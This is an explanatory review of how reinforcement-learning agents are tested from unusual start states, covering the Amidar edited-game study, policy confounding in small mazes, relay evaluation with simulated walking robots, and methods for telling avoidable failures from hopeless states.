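Robotics researchers now vary the start state on a large scale. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as moving objects on a table. Researchers mostly use it to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) adds seven kinds of change, including changes to the arm's initial position. *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes the change in initial position as randomising either the joint angles or the position and orientation of the gripper. The tester sets the new pose directly, but the result resembles a perturbed rollout's, because the arm could usually have moved there by itself.

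Perturbations can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and, without further training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. Its success rate was 60.77% with a changed arm pose (1,550 runs), 65.67% with a moved camera, 83.86% with a reworded instruction and 94.92% with different lighting. *RoboSeed* cautions that the kinds of change differ in difficulty, so these figures don't establish that the model is inherently more sensitive to arm pose than to camera pose.

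Overall results vary widely between models. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports totals across all seven kinds of change of 84.6% for a model called π0.5, above ABot-M0's total, and 71.4% for one called OpenVLA-OFT, below it. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for its own model with a changed arm pose, 6.5 points above the best competitor. The task must therefore be possible from most of the changed poses, so ABot-M0's failures are hard to blame on impossible starts. The two models score almost the same from the usual start, at 96.75% and 98.2%, but are 35 points apart from a changed pose.

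## What happened when all three methods were applied to the same agents?

In 2018, Witty and colleagues tested the same agents with human starts, agent swaps and perturbed rollouts, all in the game Amidar. They also tested them in edited versions of the game that begin in states nobody could reach by playing. The agents are now old, but since every test used the same agents and game, neither can explain why results were worse on one test than another.

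### Amidar and its editable copy

In Amidar, the player moves along a maze of tracks made up of 88 line segments and scores points the first time it travels along each one. Five enemies move along the same tracks, and touching one ends the episode. Witty and colleagues wrote Intervenidar, a close copy of the game in which a tester can edit the internal state by removing enemies, marking segments as already filled, adding new segments or placing the player elsewhere.

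By default, the enemies in Intervenidar follow a fixed timetable that imitates their movements in the Atari game, and they don't respond to the player. The three sampling methods can therefore vary where the player is and which segments are filled, but not where the enemies are at a given step. At step 300, for example, all five enemies are in the same places whether a person, another agent or the test agent has been playing. Since the human takeovers happened at only nine different steps, the human starts contained nine arrangements of the enemies. If an agent had memorised the enemies' timetable, it would still be correct after every takeover.

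### Ten agents

The baseline agent was a DQN with three improvements: double Q-learning (van Hasselt and colleagues), prioritised replay (Schaul and colleagues) and a dueling network. A dueling network separately estimates how good a state is and how each action compares with the others, then combines the two estimates. The agent's training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

Witty and colleagues compared this agent with nine variants:

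- Four were copies of the baseline saved earlier in training, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions.
- Two had to take 30 or 50 random actions at the beginning of every training episode.
- Three had smaller networks. One had half as many units in the fully connected layers, which turn the processed image into action values. Another had half as many channels in the convolutional layers, which process the image, and the last had one convolutional layer fewer.

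The variants are based on standard remedies from supervised learning, where a program often generalises better with more data, more varied data or a smaller network that can't memorise as much. Longer training is an imperfect substitute for more data, though, because a reinforcement-learning agent's policy changes as it trains, and so do the states it learns from.

### How they built the start states

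For the human starts, four people played 30 games each. Witty and colleagues randomly chose 75 recordings that lasted more than 1,000 steps and took a state every 100 steps from step 100 to step 900, for a total of 675 start states. The length requirement removes some hopeless positions, because the person survived at least another 100 steps after the last takeover point and another 900 after the first. It's a much weaker filter than the one in relay evaluation because it ignores how many points the person went on to score. It also excludes people's shortest games, which may contain difficult situations that would be useful for testing.

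The source agents for the agent swaps were the baseline, the agent with 50 random opening actions and the three agents with smaller networks. When one of these five was the test agent, its start states came from the other four. The test agent again took over at the nine steps from 100 to 900. The game is deterministic, so if the source agents also acted deterministically, each could supply only nine different states, and the baseline's swap test had at most 36. All the source agents had learned the same game with the same algorithm, and Witty and colleagues don't report how much the source agents' states overlapped with the test agent's own.

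The perturbed rollouts used the same nine steps, each followed by 10 or 20 random actions.

The edited games provide a comparison with states that none of the three methods can reach. Witty and colleagues made five kinds of edit, always before the game began. For each kind, they also trained a separate benchmark agent in games edited that way, to see how well an agent could do with practice. The last column gives the benchmark agent's return as a share of the baseline's.

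| Edit | Change before the game begins | Benchmark agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies removed | One to four randomly chosen enemies are missing | 14% |
| Enemy shifted | One randomly chosen enemy is 1 to 20 steps further along its path | 74% |
| Segment added | The maze has one new vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
| Segments filled | One to four segments, none next to each other, are already filled | 77% |
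| Player moved | The player starts on a random free tile, with at least one tile between it and any enemy | 90% |

Playing the game can't produce these states, whether a person, a source agent or a burst of random actions controls the player. The player fills segments by travelling along them, so in an ordinary game the filled segments form a connected trail from the starting point. The player can't fill two separate segments without filling something in between, or reach the far side of the maze with the whole board still empty.

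The edits also help find the cause of a failure. In a human start, the player's position and the pattern of filled segments usually both differ from what the agent is used to, so a bad result doesn't show which of them caused the failure. An edit changes only one of them.

The benchmark agents serve roughly the same purpose as the reference failure rate in an agent swap. An agent trained with a moved player earned 90% of the baseline's return, so good scores are possible from those starts. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, which is odd because a game with fewer enemies should be easier. Witty and colleagues don't explain this. A poor training run seems more likely than a lack of available points, so we can't treat a low benchmark as the most an agent could earn.

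The human starts, agent swaps and perturbed rollouts had no benchmark agents. For the human starts, the points each person went on to score from the same state would have been a useful substitute, and the recordings must have contained them.

### Overestimates everywhere, and an agent that stood still

From its usual start, the baseline agent predicted its return fairly well, with small errors that were too high about as often as too low. In every off-policy and unreachable condition, it predicted more reward than it went on to get.

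The agent did worst when Witty and colleagues filled segments or moved the player. It mostly stood still in these games and often lost without covering a single segment. In one example, they filled one segment and changed nothing else. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the edit had put it slightly closer to finishing the level.

Witty and colleagues present most of these results as charts without exact figures, so the size of the gap between methods is hard to state. They express each return as a share of the return from the unedited start. This makes late takeovers look somewhat worse than they are, because by step 900 the source agent has already collected some of the points, which can't be earned again. The agent did worst in the edited games, even though the board there was full or nearly full of points, so the amount of reward left probably doesn't explain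 the ranking.

Their comparison of episode lengths is less convincing. They report that episodes were consistently shorter in the edited games, but their plots of the off-policy tests include the steps before the takeover. An episode with a takeover at step 900 therefore lasts at least 900 steps, whereas an edited game can end almost at once.

They also found a strong negative correlation between value estimate error and return, meaning that the agent overestimated more where it earned less. Part of this relationship follows from how the error is calculated. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 10 from two states, then gets 9 from one and 2 from the other. Its errors are 1 and 8, and the second is larger only because the return was lower while the prediction was the same. The chart exaggerates the effect because it divides each error by the return in the same condition. In the example,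 this gives 1/9 (0.11) for the first state and 8/2 (4) for the second, so an eightfold increase in error appears as a 36-fold increase on the chart.

The finding is still informative, because an agent that plays badly can predict its low return correctly. The baseline agent's predictions didn't fall far enough to match its results. Its value estimate would therefore have been a poor warning sign on Amidar, since it was too optimistic in the states where a warning would have been useful. Witty and colleagues read the correlation more broadly, as a sign that choosing good actions and estimating value correctly are related abilities. Their plots of sample runs, which show predicted and obtained return as separate lines, are better evidence for this than the correlation.

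Witty and colleagues also recorded the activity of the network's last layer for each edited start state and measured how far it was from the activity produced by states in the training data. The distance was greatest for states with moved players or filled segments, where the agent did worst. They conclude that the agent doesn't "recognize" these states. They note that a network could also fail by treating two importantly different states as nearly the same, but they didn't find this in the worst cases. They report these distances only for the edited games, so it remains open whether human starts produced activity equally far from that seen in training.

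### Random openings helped most

The agent with 50 random opening actions did better than the baseline in every condition. From human starts and in all five kinds of edited game, its return was almost twice the baseline's. When an enemy was shifted, its return came close to that of the benchmark agent, which had trained on that change.

When each game begins with 50 random actions, the agent can't learn just one route through the maze, timed to the enemies' movements, because it starts from a slightly different place at a slightly different time in every episode. This may be why the random actions help an agent that takes over from a person 900 steps later. They probably didn't take the agent to many of the human states, since on a straight line 50 random moves would typically take the player only about seven cells from where it started.

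*Explore-Go* (2024) argues that this should also help in states the agent could never have reached in training. Its example is an environment whose background colour varies. If the agent trains on only a few states, the colour may happen to match the right action, and the agent may learn to act on it. Training on more states where the right action is "down", with various backgrounds, makes the agent more likely to learn to ignore the colour, so it should cope better with a colour it has never seen. The argument fits the Amidar result, although Witty and colleagues didn't test which features their agents had learned to ignore.

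The doubled return is still very low where the baseline's return had almost vanished. The perturbed rollouts are also an easier test for this agent than for the others, since it had practised continuing after random actions in every training episode. The human starts and edited games are better evidence of a real improvement because they are less like its training.

Longer training, by contrast, slightly lowered scores on the generalisation tests, though it raised the return from the usual start. Witty and colleagues call the difference minimal, and because the copies of the agent they compared were all saved from the same training run, it could be a peculiarity of that run. Still, a rising score from the usual start does not guarantee that an agent is also improving from other states.

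Of the smaller networks, the one with half-sized fully connected layers improved most across the tests. Removing a convolutional layer also helped, particularly when the edits involved enemies.

In a final experiment, Witty and colleagues tested whether the agents that generalised better had also learned a more useful way of processing the image. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers for 25 million steps in a changed game, where the enemies chose their direction from the tracks around them instead of following the timetable. The agents first trained with random openings had no consistent advantage in this game. The improvement from random openings may therefore lie mostly in the layers that choose the action, or it may be specific to the original enemy movements.

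### How far the Amidar result reaches

These results all come from one unusually predictable game. Its fixed timetable rewards an agent for learning exact timings, so a game with unpredictable enemies might have produced a less brittle agent. Different tests might also have been hardest for the agents, since human starts and swaps would then have included unfamiliar enemy positions as well.

The agents also all belong to the DQN family, and Witty and colleagues don't report training any of them more than once. The second limitation weakens the comparison between variants more than the main finding. Lan and colleagues later found that robot agents trained with the same method could differ enormously in how often they failed after a takeover, so one agent with random openings beating one without them is at best weak evidence that random openings help. The overestimates and the motionless agent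 are harder to attribute to chance, because they appeared across many start states. Lan and colleagues' results also show that agents outside the DQN family can do very badly after a takeover, though that study used only agent swaps.

The study is weaker as a comparison of the three sampling methods. Human starts came from 75 recordings, while the swap states came from a handful of closely related agents. The perturbed rollouts stayed near each agent's own path. If the baseline did better after a swap than from a human start, swaps might be an easier test in general, or these source agents might only have played much like the baseline. Training source agents with a different algorithm and measuring the overlap between their states and the test agent's would have helped distinguish these explanations.

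The claims became somewhat narrower over time. *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a short 2018 workshop paper by Witty, Lee and colleagues, reported the same main findings for the baseline agent. It used four variants as source agents but gave no results for the variants themselves. A journal version of the full study followed in 2021, with Kaleigh Clary as an additional author. Its abstract has an added sentence saying that the analyses focus on DQNs, the agents "that kicked off the modern era of deep RL". This restriction is sensible because the title still refers to deep reinforcement learning as a whole.

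### Later tests with edited Atari games

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced modified versions of many more Atari games and tested agents trained only on the originals. Most changes to the colours or gameplay lowered the agents' scores, while most human scores rose. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents did worse when the walls were in different places, which suggests that they had learned a fixed route rather than how to navigate a maze.

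The modified games were not too hard to learn, since agents trained on them with PPO and C51 mastered the changes. C51 is a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns instead of one average. Witty and colleagues ran the same check with their benchmark agents, but the result was clearer here.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) write that reinforcement-learning agents can't adapt to a changed task without further training. They also object that most robustness tests make the task harder for people too. A drop in an agent's score is then hard to blame on the agent alone. Changes that don't lower people's scores avoid this problem, and most of the changes in *HackAtari* were of this kind. The agents whose scores fell there had trained with PPO, which isn't a version of DQN, so the weakness in edited games isn't limited to the DQN family tested in the Amidar study.

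Like the agents, the people in *HackAtari* had practised only on the original games, but they coped better with the changes. Part of their advantage comes from the set-up, since people keep learning during the test while the agent's network stays fixed. Letting the agents keep learning too would have made the comparison more equal, but it would no longer have measured how well they could play when they first encountered the change.

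Many of these modifications are also a different kind of test from an unusual start state. Moving the walls of a maze changes where an action can lead for the entire game, and Witty and colleagues would describe a change to the transition function as a test of transfer to a new environment. Their own added segment is a borderline case, and counts as a new state of the same game only because they treat the maze's layout as part of the state. The filled segments and moved players count as new states either way, because the rules are exactly those of the training game. Once the agent starts moving, it can get back to parts of the maze it knows well, so its failure to move at all is harder to excuse.

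## Why do trained agents fail from states they could have reached?

Trained agents fail in states outside their own trajectories partly because they have had too little practice there, but that doesn't explain why an agent would lose an ability it had earlier in training. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, attribute this loss to an effect they call policy confounding. As an agent settles on one policy, it keeps repeating the same few trajectories. Information that matters elsewhere in the environment becomes redundant on those trajectories, and the agent can stop using it without losing any reward.

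### How position replaces the signal in the Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left, sees a green or purple signal, and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the right-hand end. The correct goal earns 1 point, the wrong goal loses 1 point and every step subtracts 0.1, so shorter routes score higher. The signal appears only at the start, but the agent receives its past observations, so it can look the signal up later.

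An agent that wanders through the maze needs the signal at the end, when it has to choose a goal. A trained agent moves up immediately if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then follows a separate path to each goal. After the first step, it is on the upper path only if the signal was green, so it can choose every later move from its position alone. This works only if the two paths don't overlap.

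Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in this maze and tested them in a copy with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent on the upper path slide to the lower one, and vice versa. The trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal, and their average return dropped. An agent that still used the signal would have crossed back. Because the ice changes the transition function, this is a test in an altered environment. But the ice only serves to move the agent onto the other path, and a tester could do the same in the original maze by restoring a saved state.

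### Representations that are sufficient only under one policy

For Suau and colleagues, a state representation keeps some of the observed variables and drops the rest, so states that differ only in the dropped variables fall into the same group. The representation is Markov if, for every action, all the states in a group give the same reward and the same probabilities of moving to each group. In the T-Maze, the signal and the current position together are enough for a Markov representation.

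A π-Markov representation has to meet these conditions only in the states that the policy π visits, and only for the actions that π takes there. After the first step, position alone is enough for the trained agent. The difference appears when we compare two rewards:

reward at the green goal, when the agent follows π = +1

reward at the green goal, when someone puts the agent there = +1 or −1

In the first case the signal must have been green, because the agent goes to that goal only after a green signal, but in the second it could have been either colour. A representation is confounded by the policy if its predictions change in this way depending on whether the agent reached a state by following the policy or was placed there. Off-trajectory tests can expose this confounding because they place agents in states, while the usual evaluation measures only the first case.

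The reciter on the five-by-five grid has the same problem. On its own path the piece is always in row 3, so it needs only the column. It would then treat square (3, 4) like (3, 3), predict a return of 1 and get 0. The steerer still checks the row, but doing so earns it no extra reward on its usual path. If it used a neural network and kept training there, its rewards would not stop it from becoming a reciter. An agent with a separate table entry for every square avoids this problem, because updating one square leaves the others unchanged.

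The agent may also rely on information that should be irrelevant. In another of Suau and colleagues' examples, the agent sees both its position and a clock. If it always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, it can tell where it is from the clock and ignore the position input. The enemies' fixed timetable in Amidar could serve as a similar clock, although nobody has tested whether the Amidar agents used it that way.

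### When the habit forms, and what prevents it

Suau and colleagues used two more small environments, Key2Door and Diversion. In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. It learns that it always has the key when it gets near the door. The test then starts it near the door without the key, which is an off-policy start that leaves the environment's rules unchanged. In Diversion, a sign blocks the agent's usual row and forces it into another. The agent can always see which row it is in, so policy confounding doesn't require hidden information.

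PPO and DQN agents were each trained ten times in every environment. PPO's return in the altered versions first rose along with its ordinary return, then fell once the agent had settled on one trajectory. DQN still played optimally in both the ordinary and altered versions long after its policy had settled. Its replay buffer contained experience from many earlier policies, including trajectories where the shortcut failed.

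DQN did well in the icy T-Maze when its replay buffer held its last 100,000 experiences, but got worse when the buffer held only 10,000. In the smaller buffer, recent and nearly identical runs soon replaced all the varied ones. Letting the small-buffer agent take random actions 10% of the time, instead of reducing its exploration to zero, prevented the decline. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones had the same effect.

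Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door, where a rough calculation suggests that they almost never produce the one situation that would correct the agent's habit: reaching the test position without the key. In a later version of the Key2Door corridor, the agent starts four steps from that position and can only move left or right. If the environment replaces 20% of its moves at random, half of the replacements match the agent's own choice, so it moves the wrong way about 10% of the time. To reach the test position without the key, it has to move the wrong way four times in a row, which happens about once in 10,000 episodes.

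These results show that the agents failed off their usual paths, but not what information they had stopped using. To test this, Suau and colleagues gave the trained PPO network the same history twice, once with the colour of the signal switched, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, switching the colour changed them a great deal in the top right cell of the maze. By 100,000 steps it had no effect there and changed them only at the start of the maze. This is the paper's strongest evidence for policy confounding, because it shows that the agent learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped. But all three environments were designed to produce the effect, and the researchers leave open how common it is in realistic tasks.

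### Whether the learning rule can break the habit

DQN's protection came from its old data, which PPO doesn't keep. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) argues that the way methods like PPO weight their new data can give them some protection. These methods make an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. The simplest weight is the action's value Q, the expected return after taking it. Most implementations instead use the advantage, which is Q minus the state's average value V.

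If the agent's representation contains only its position, V is an average over all the states that share that position. Suau shows that the advantage then equals

advantage = (1 − p) × (Q − Q_rest),

where p is the share of this combination of state and action among everything the agent does at that position, and Q_rest is the average value of the other combinations. Common combinations therefore get small weights and rare ones get large weights. The table shows the effect for the step towards the door in Key2Door, at the position next to the door. Each row is a policy with a different chance of choosing the best action.

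| Chance of best action | Has the key at this position | Q, with key | Q, without key | Advantage, with key | Advantage, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, stepping towards the door with the key makes up 0.832 × 0.5, or 41.6%, of what happens at this position. The other combinations have an average value of about 0.48, so the advantage is 0.584 × 0.52, or about 0.305.

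An agent that learns from Q gets a full push towards the door every time it goes there with the key. When it goes without the key, the weight is 0, so it learns nothing from the mistake. An agent that learns from the advantage gets a strong push away from the door when it makes that mistake. As its policy improves, the familiar step with the key affects it less and less.

Suau tested this in the same three environments with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler method of the same family. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and the altered versions, while those trained on Q did poorly in the altered ones. Suau points out that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the difference between the rows of the table. This could explain why PPO failed in the earlier results even though it normally uses advantages. In Key2Door,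 PPO with this rescaling again failed the altered test.

Advantages may also have helped because the agents trained on them kept using several routes in the T-Maze, while the agents trained on Q settled on one route per signal. Varied routes alone would make position a less reliable stand-in for the signal, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the weighting itself. Larger batches, which are more likely to include rare cases, helped agents trained on Q in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks and says that using the advantage doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes of reward. The proof also assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from complete runs, not entirely with a network that drops the same information.

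### Postures and value estimates in walking robots

The robots in relay evaluation are a harder test of the explanation. Lan and colleagues mapped states from six Humanoid agents in two dimensions and found almost no overlap. They also watched the robots run, and saw that each SAC agent kept its upper body balanced by holding it in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. A test agent therefore takes over a body in a posture it doesn't use, and has to move it into its own posture without falling.

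Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding. An agent that always runs in one posture can learn the best action for each moment of its own stride, and may rely on features that are uninformative in another posture. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested which features the robot agents used.

SAC agents' value estimates, which predict the discounted reward that will follow an action, provide some evidence on this. On Humanoid, the estimates averaged about 590 in the agents' own states. In states from other SAC agents, they averaged 305 where the test agent went on to survive and 103 where it failed. An agent that had discarded all the information that distinguishes unfamiliar states from its own should have given them all an estimate near 590, as the reciter does. The SAC network evidently retains some of this information, but the agent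 still can't use it to act well.

The error is also in the opposite direction from the one on Amidar, where the agent overestimated its return. SAC agents that survived a takeover earned about 5.5 points per step. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, an endless run at that rate is worth about 550, so an estimate of 305 is much too low. SAC learns two value estimates and trains on the lower one, which may make it underestimate returns in states where the two disagree.

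The estimates could serve as a warning sign, but a tester can't set one threshold for every source agent. The estimate averaged 145 for states from TD3 agents where the test agent failed, but only 140 for states from SA-PPO agents where it survived. On Hopper, the gap between survived and failed states nearly disappears, with estimates of 355 and 337 for states from SAC agents.

### Retraining as a test of the explanation

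If agents fail because they have practised on too narrow a set of states, widening that set should help. Lan and colleagues trained up to 16 additional SAC agents and collected states from the best three-quarters of their runs. A new SAC agent then began about 90% of its training runs in one of these states, playing up to 100 steps from there, and began the rest at the usual start.

Training with states from 16 agents reduced the failure rate on other SAC agents' Humanoid states from 38.0% to 13.2%. With states from only one agent, it rose to 55.7%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the new agent overfitted to that agent's trajectories, but failure rates vary so much between SAC agents that the rise might be chance. Both versions interrupted training in the same way and started the same number of runs mid-trajectory, so the improvement with 16 agents must have come from the variety of the states.

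This method is expensive, since sixteen extra agents and the final one need 51 million simulated steps in total. Lan and colleagues' cheaper alternative, Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), takes the extra start states from the agent's own past:

1. After each training run, the program scores every state by the reward earned in the next 50 steps.
2. It stores a state if its score is in the top three-quarters of recent scores.
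3. For about 90% of new runs, it draws five stored states at random, leaving out any whose scores have become too low by the agent's current standards.
4. It starts the run from the one of the five with the lowest current value estimate, and the agent plays up to 100 steps.
5. The other runs begin at the usual start, and the agent learns from all of them in the ordinary way.

The selection favours states that the agent once handled well but now expects low returns from. The table compares failure rates on Humanoid for agents trained in these ways.

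| Training of the SAC test agent | SAC states | TD3 states | PPO states | SA-PPO states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 33.6% | 48.8% | 83.8% |
| With states from 1 other agent | 55.7% | 40.0% | 59.3% | 90.8% |
| With states from 4 other agents | 24.0% | 15.0% | 30.6% | 71.9% |
| With states from 8 other agents | 11.4% | 7.3% | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| With states from 16 other agents | 13.2% | 7.8% | 25.0% | 58.1% |
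| STA, stored state chosen at random | 19.7% | 9.3% | 26.1% | 64.2% |
| STA, lowest estimate of five | 5.8% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 25.2% |
| Ordinary, with unlimited replay buffer | 34.1% | 24.0% | 43.4% | 80.1% |

STA beat the 16 extra agents on Humanoid while using no more simulated steps than ordinary SAC training. It also didn't harm normal play. The average return from the usual start was 5,899 points, compared with 5,650 for ordinary SAC. On Walker2d and Hopper, STA also cut failure rates by more than half, but the 16 extra agents generally did better. Lan and colleagues suggest that 16 agents are enough to cover most ways of hopping on one leg. They compared several STA settings on relay failure rates, then used one for Humanoid and another for Walker2d and Hopper, so the best results may slightly overstate how well STA works.

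The STA agent learned to return to its usual way of running from other states, so its improvement doesn't seem to come only from having visited more of them. On the two-dimensional map, its stored states covered more ground than those of the six ordinary agents but still left many areas empty. The agent also still ran in one posture. When it took over from another agent, it changed the robot's posture to its own and kept running.

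A larger replay buffer was enough to protect DQN in the T-Maze, but it didn't reliably help SAC (last row of the table). When Lan and colleagues let SAC keep all three million of its training steps instead of the latest million, the failure rate on SAC states fell only from 38.0% to 34.1%, and on Walker2d it rose from 26.9% to 41.3%. STA may work so much better because an agent that starts again from an old state finds out what happens when its *current* policy acts there, while stored experience only records what happened after the actions it took at the time.

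### Training from human states and from wider exploration

Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, had already trained agents from states reached by a human player, but to help the agents find rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, rewards are so far from the usual start that a DQN agent hardly ever finds one by random exploration. Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 checkpoints per game from a person's play and began every training episode at one of them. Each episode lasted at most 30 seconds of game time.

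Hosu and Rebedea then tested the agents with human starts. They describe the test as using 100 checkpoints that the agent hadn't trained from, although an earlier passage reads as if training and testing used the same checkpoints. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 379 points and a random player scored 177. In Private Eye, the agent scored 1,264 and the random player scored −41. The agent had therefore learned something it could use from new states, but they didn't test an agent trained from the usual start on the same checkpoints. Their results also don't show how far the new checkpoints were from those used in training.

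In another experiment, the agent started normally but had a second replay buffer containing 1.2 million frames of human play. It scored only 218 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The scores aren't directly comparable, because this agent trained for 15 million frames and the one that started from states in the human play trained for 50 million. Still, they are consistent with the unlimited-buffer result on Humanoid, where having the data also helped less than starting from the states.

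In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, then tested them with combinations of start, goal and doorways that they could not have reached in training. Adding some random moves to the replay buffer left the training score almost unchanged and slightly improved the test score, but it made the agents' value estimates less accurate across the training environments.

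DQN learns the value of a move partly from its own estimate for the next state. If a random move leads to a state where the agent has never acted, that estimate may be little better than a guess, and the agent learns from it. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore begin each training episode with pure exploration, then have the agent play normally from wherever it ends up. This method, Explore-Go, gave better test scores than adding random moves and kept the value error low. The random opening actions that helped on Amidar are a basic version of the same idea.

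Weltevrede and colleagues also improved test scores by combining the method with PPO, SAC and other algorithms, in environments that included simulated robots and first-person games. They caution that their results don't fully isolate the trade-off between wider coverage and value error. They consider it trivial that training on more reachable states helps an agent in reachable states, and they focus on unreachable ones. However, that benefit in reachable states is much of what a tester would see when using human starts, agent swaps and perturbed rollouts.

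A second agent can also vary the starting states by taking the learner somewhere new. Kaubek (2024), in *Investigation into the Effect of Replay Buffer Diversity on Generalizability*, trained such an agent and also tried relying on the learner's own exploration. Both methods improved adaptability in a small grid environment.

### Other explanations for the failures

A lack of data from the states where agents fail could also explain most of the retraining results. The T-Maze is the clearest evidence that more is involved, because PPO's return on the ice rose before it fell. The agent had enough data to cope at one point, then lost the ability as it continued to train on other data. We don't know whether this happened with the robots. Lan and colleagues report relay failure rates only for fully trained agents, so SAC may have forgotten how to run from other postures or may never have learned.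 Running the relay test at intervals during training would distinguish the two.

Inaccurate value estimates probably contribute to the failures, but they can't be the whole cause. Adding random moves in the four-room grid made the estimates less accurate but improved test scores. On Humanoid, the SAC agents that survived a takeover had value estimates that were far too low, yet they ran about as well as usual. PPO doesn't use its value estimates to choose actions during a test, yet its Humanoid agents failed from most of the states where they took over. Poor estimates could still have harmed what PPO learned during training.

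Limited network capacity is the least convincing explanation. Ordinary SAC and STA agents had the same network, with two layers of 256 units, and trained for the same number of steps. If that network had been too small to handle both the usual run and other agents' postures, STA should have done worse from the usual start, but it did not. On Amidar, some smaller networks generalised better than the full-sized one.

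Some states may also be harder to continue from, such as those left by the fast SA-PPO agents. Even the best STA agents failed on 25.2% of them. A slower agent has to slow down from the inherited speed while changing posture, and training on a wider range of states at its own pace may not teach it to do that.

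## What can a pass or a failure establish about generalisation?

A failure after a takeover counts against the test agent only if some other way of playing would have succeeded from the same state. A pass is evidence of generalisation only if the state was new to the agent. Even a test that meets both conditions measures the failure rate only on the states it included, and the rate when the agent is in use may be very different.

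### Could anyone have succeeded from that state?

Researchers in AI planning have studied the problem of hopeless states most directly. A planning problem has exact rules, a starting position and a goal, for example to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, call a state a bug in a policy only if another policy would do better from it. If V^π(s) is the value of state s under the tested policy, and V\*(s) is the best value any policy can achieve there, then s is a bug when

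|V\*(s) − V^π(s)| > 0.

The tests ran neural-network policies on problems they could solve from the usual start. The test states came from random walks of up to five actions, which could begin where earlier walks had ended. The walks were more likely to include actions after which the policy did badly, and left out actions that a quick check showed to be hopeless. The table gives averages per problem.

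| Kind of problem | Test states | States the policy failed from | Avoidable share of these failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 145 | 116 | 100% |
| Satellite | 114 | 105 | 100% |
| Floortile | 186 | 185 | 4.6% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 139 | 131 | 1.1% |
| Spanner | 143 | 140 | 0% |

The Spanner policy failed more often than the Blocksworld policy (98% against 80%), but only from states where no policy could have succeeded. A better policy could have avoided every failure in Blocksworld.

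The difference comes from the rules of the problems. In Blocksworld and Satellite, an agent can undo the effects of every action, so it can still reach the goal. The other three have dead ends, and a few random steps are evidently enough to enter one. A tester should therefore check whether the agent could undo the random actions before using perturbed rollouts. If it could, and has time to, every failure counts against the agent. Otherwise, the raw failure rate may be a very poor measure of the agent.

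### Controls for hopeless states

The easiest control is to let the source agent continue from the same state, and relay evaluation reports the failure rate of these continuations as its reference. If the source agent succeeds, the state was winnable, but another agent might still have succeeded where it fails. In stochastic environments a single success could be luck, so the tester should repeat the continuation and compare rates. If the test agent fails in 30% of runs from a state and the source agent in 10%, at least 20 percentage points of the test agent's failure rate were avoidable, sampling error aside.

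Perturbed rollouts have no source agent, but the test agent can partly serve as its own control. One of Steinmetz and colleagues' checks tries every sequence of two actions from the failed state, then runs the policy from each resulting state. If the policy reaches the goal from any of them, the original state was winnable. The check confirmed 88% of the avoidable failures in Satellite and 65% in Blocksworld. In VisitAll, where every failure was also avoidable, it confirmed only 20%, so a tester who discarded the unconfirmed failures would have missed most of the policy's mistakes.

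A second kind of control is a benchmark agent trained from the same kind of state, as in Witty and colleagues' edited Amidar games. It normally has the same observations and network as the test agent, so its success shows that training could have prevented the test agent's failures. But it requires a full training run for each kind of state, and a poor result may only mean that training went badly. The benchmark score is also an average, so it doesn't establish that every state was winnable.

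The third option is a planner, a program that searches for a successful sequence of actions. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that generates varied environments and tasks. Its planner tries out actions in the simulator without access to the agent's internals. When the agent fails a task, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner solves the task, and to the environment if the planner finds no solution.

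In one test by Mehta and colleagues, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. About 6,815 of 10,000 generated tasks had no solution. The agent solved all of the other 3,185, so its raw failure rate of 68% came entirely from impossible tasks. When they removed the agent's knowledge about lava, it failed about 2,138 of the solvable tasks. They generated the tasks by varying features such as the number and position of lava tiles, so impossible cases were far more common than among states from a successful agent's run.

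A planner may also fail to determine whether a task is solvable. For Flappy Bird, Mehta and colleagues list about 1,375 solvable and 933 unsolvable tasks out of 10,000, which suggests that the search left most tasks undecided. A planner may also succeed because it has information that the agent lacks. Suppose a tester places an agent between the two goals of the Frozen T-Maze without showing it the coloured signal. A planner that searches in the simulator can find the correct goal, but the agent can only guess. To count these failures against the agent, the tester would need to show that a player with the same observations could do better.

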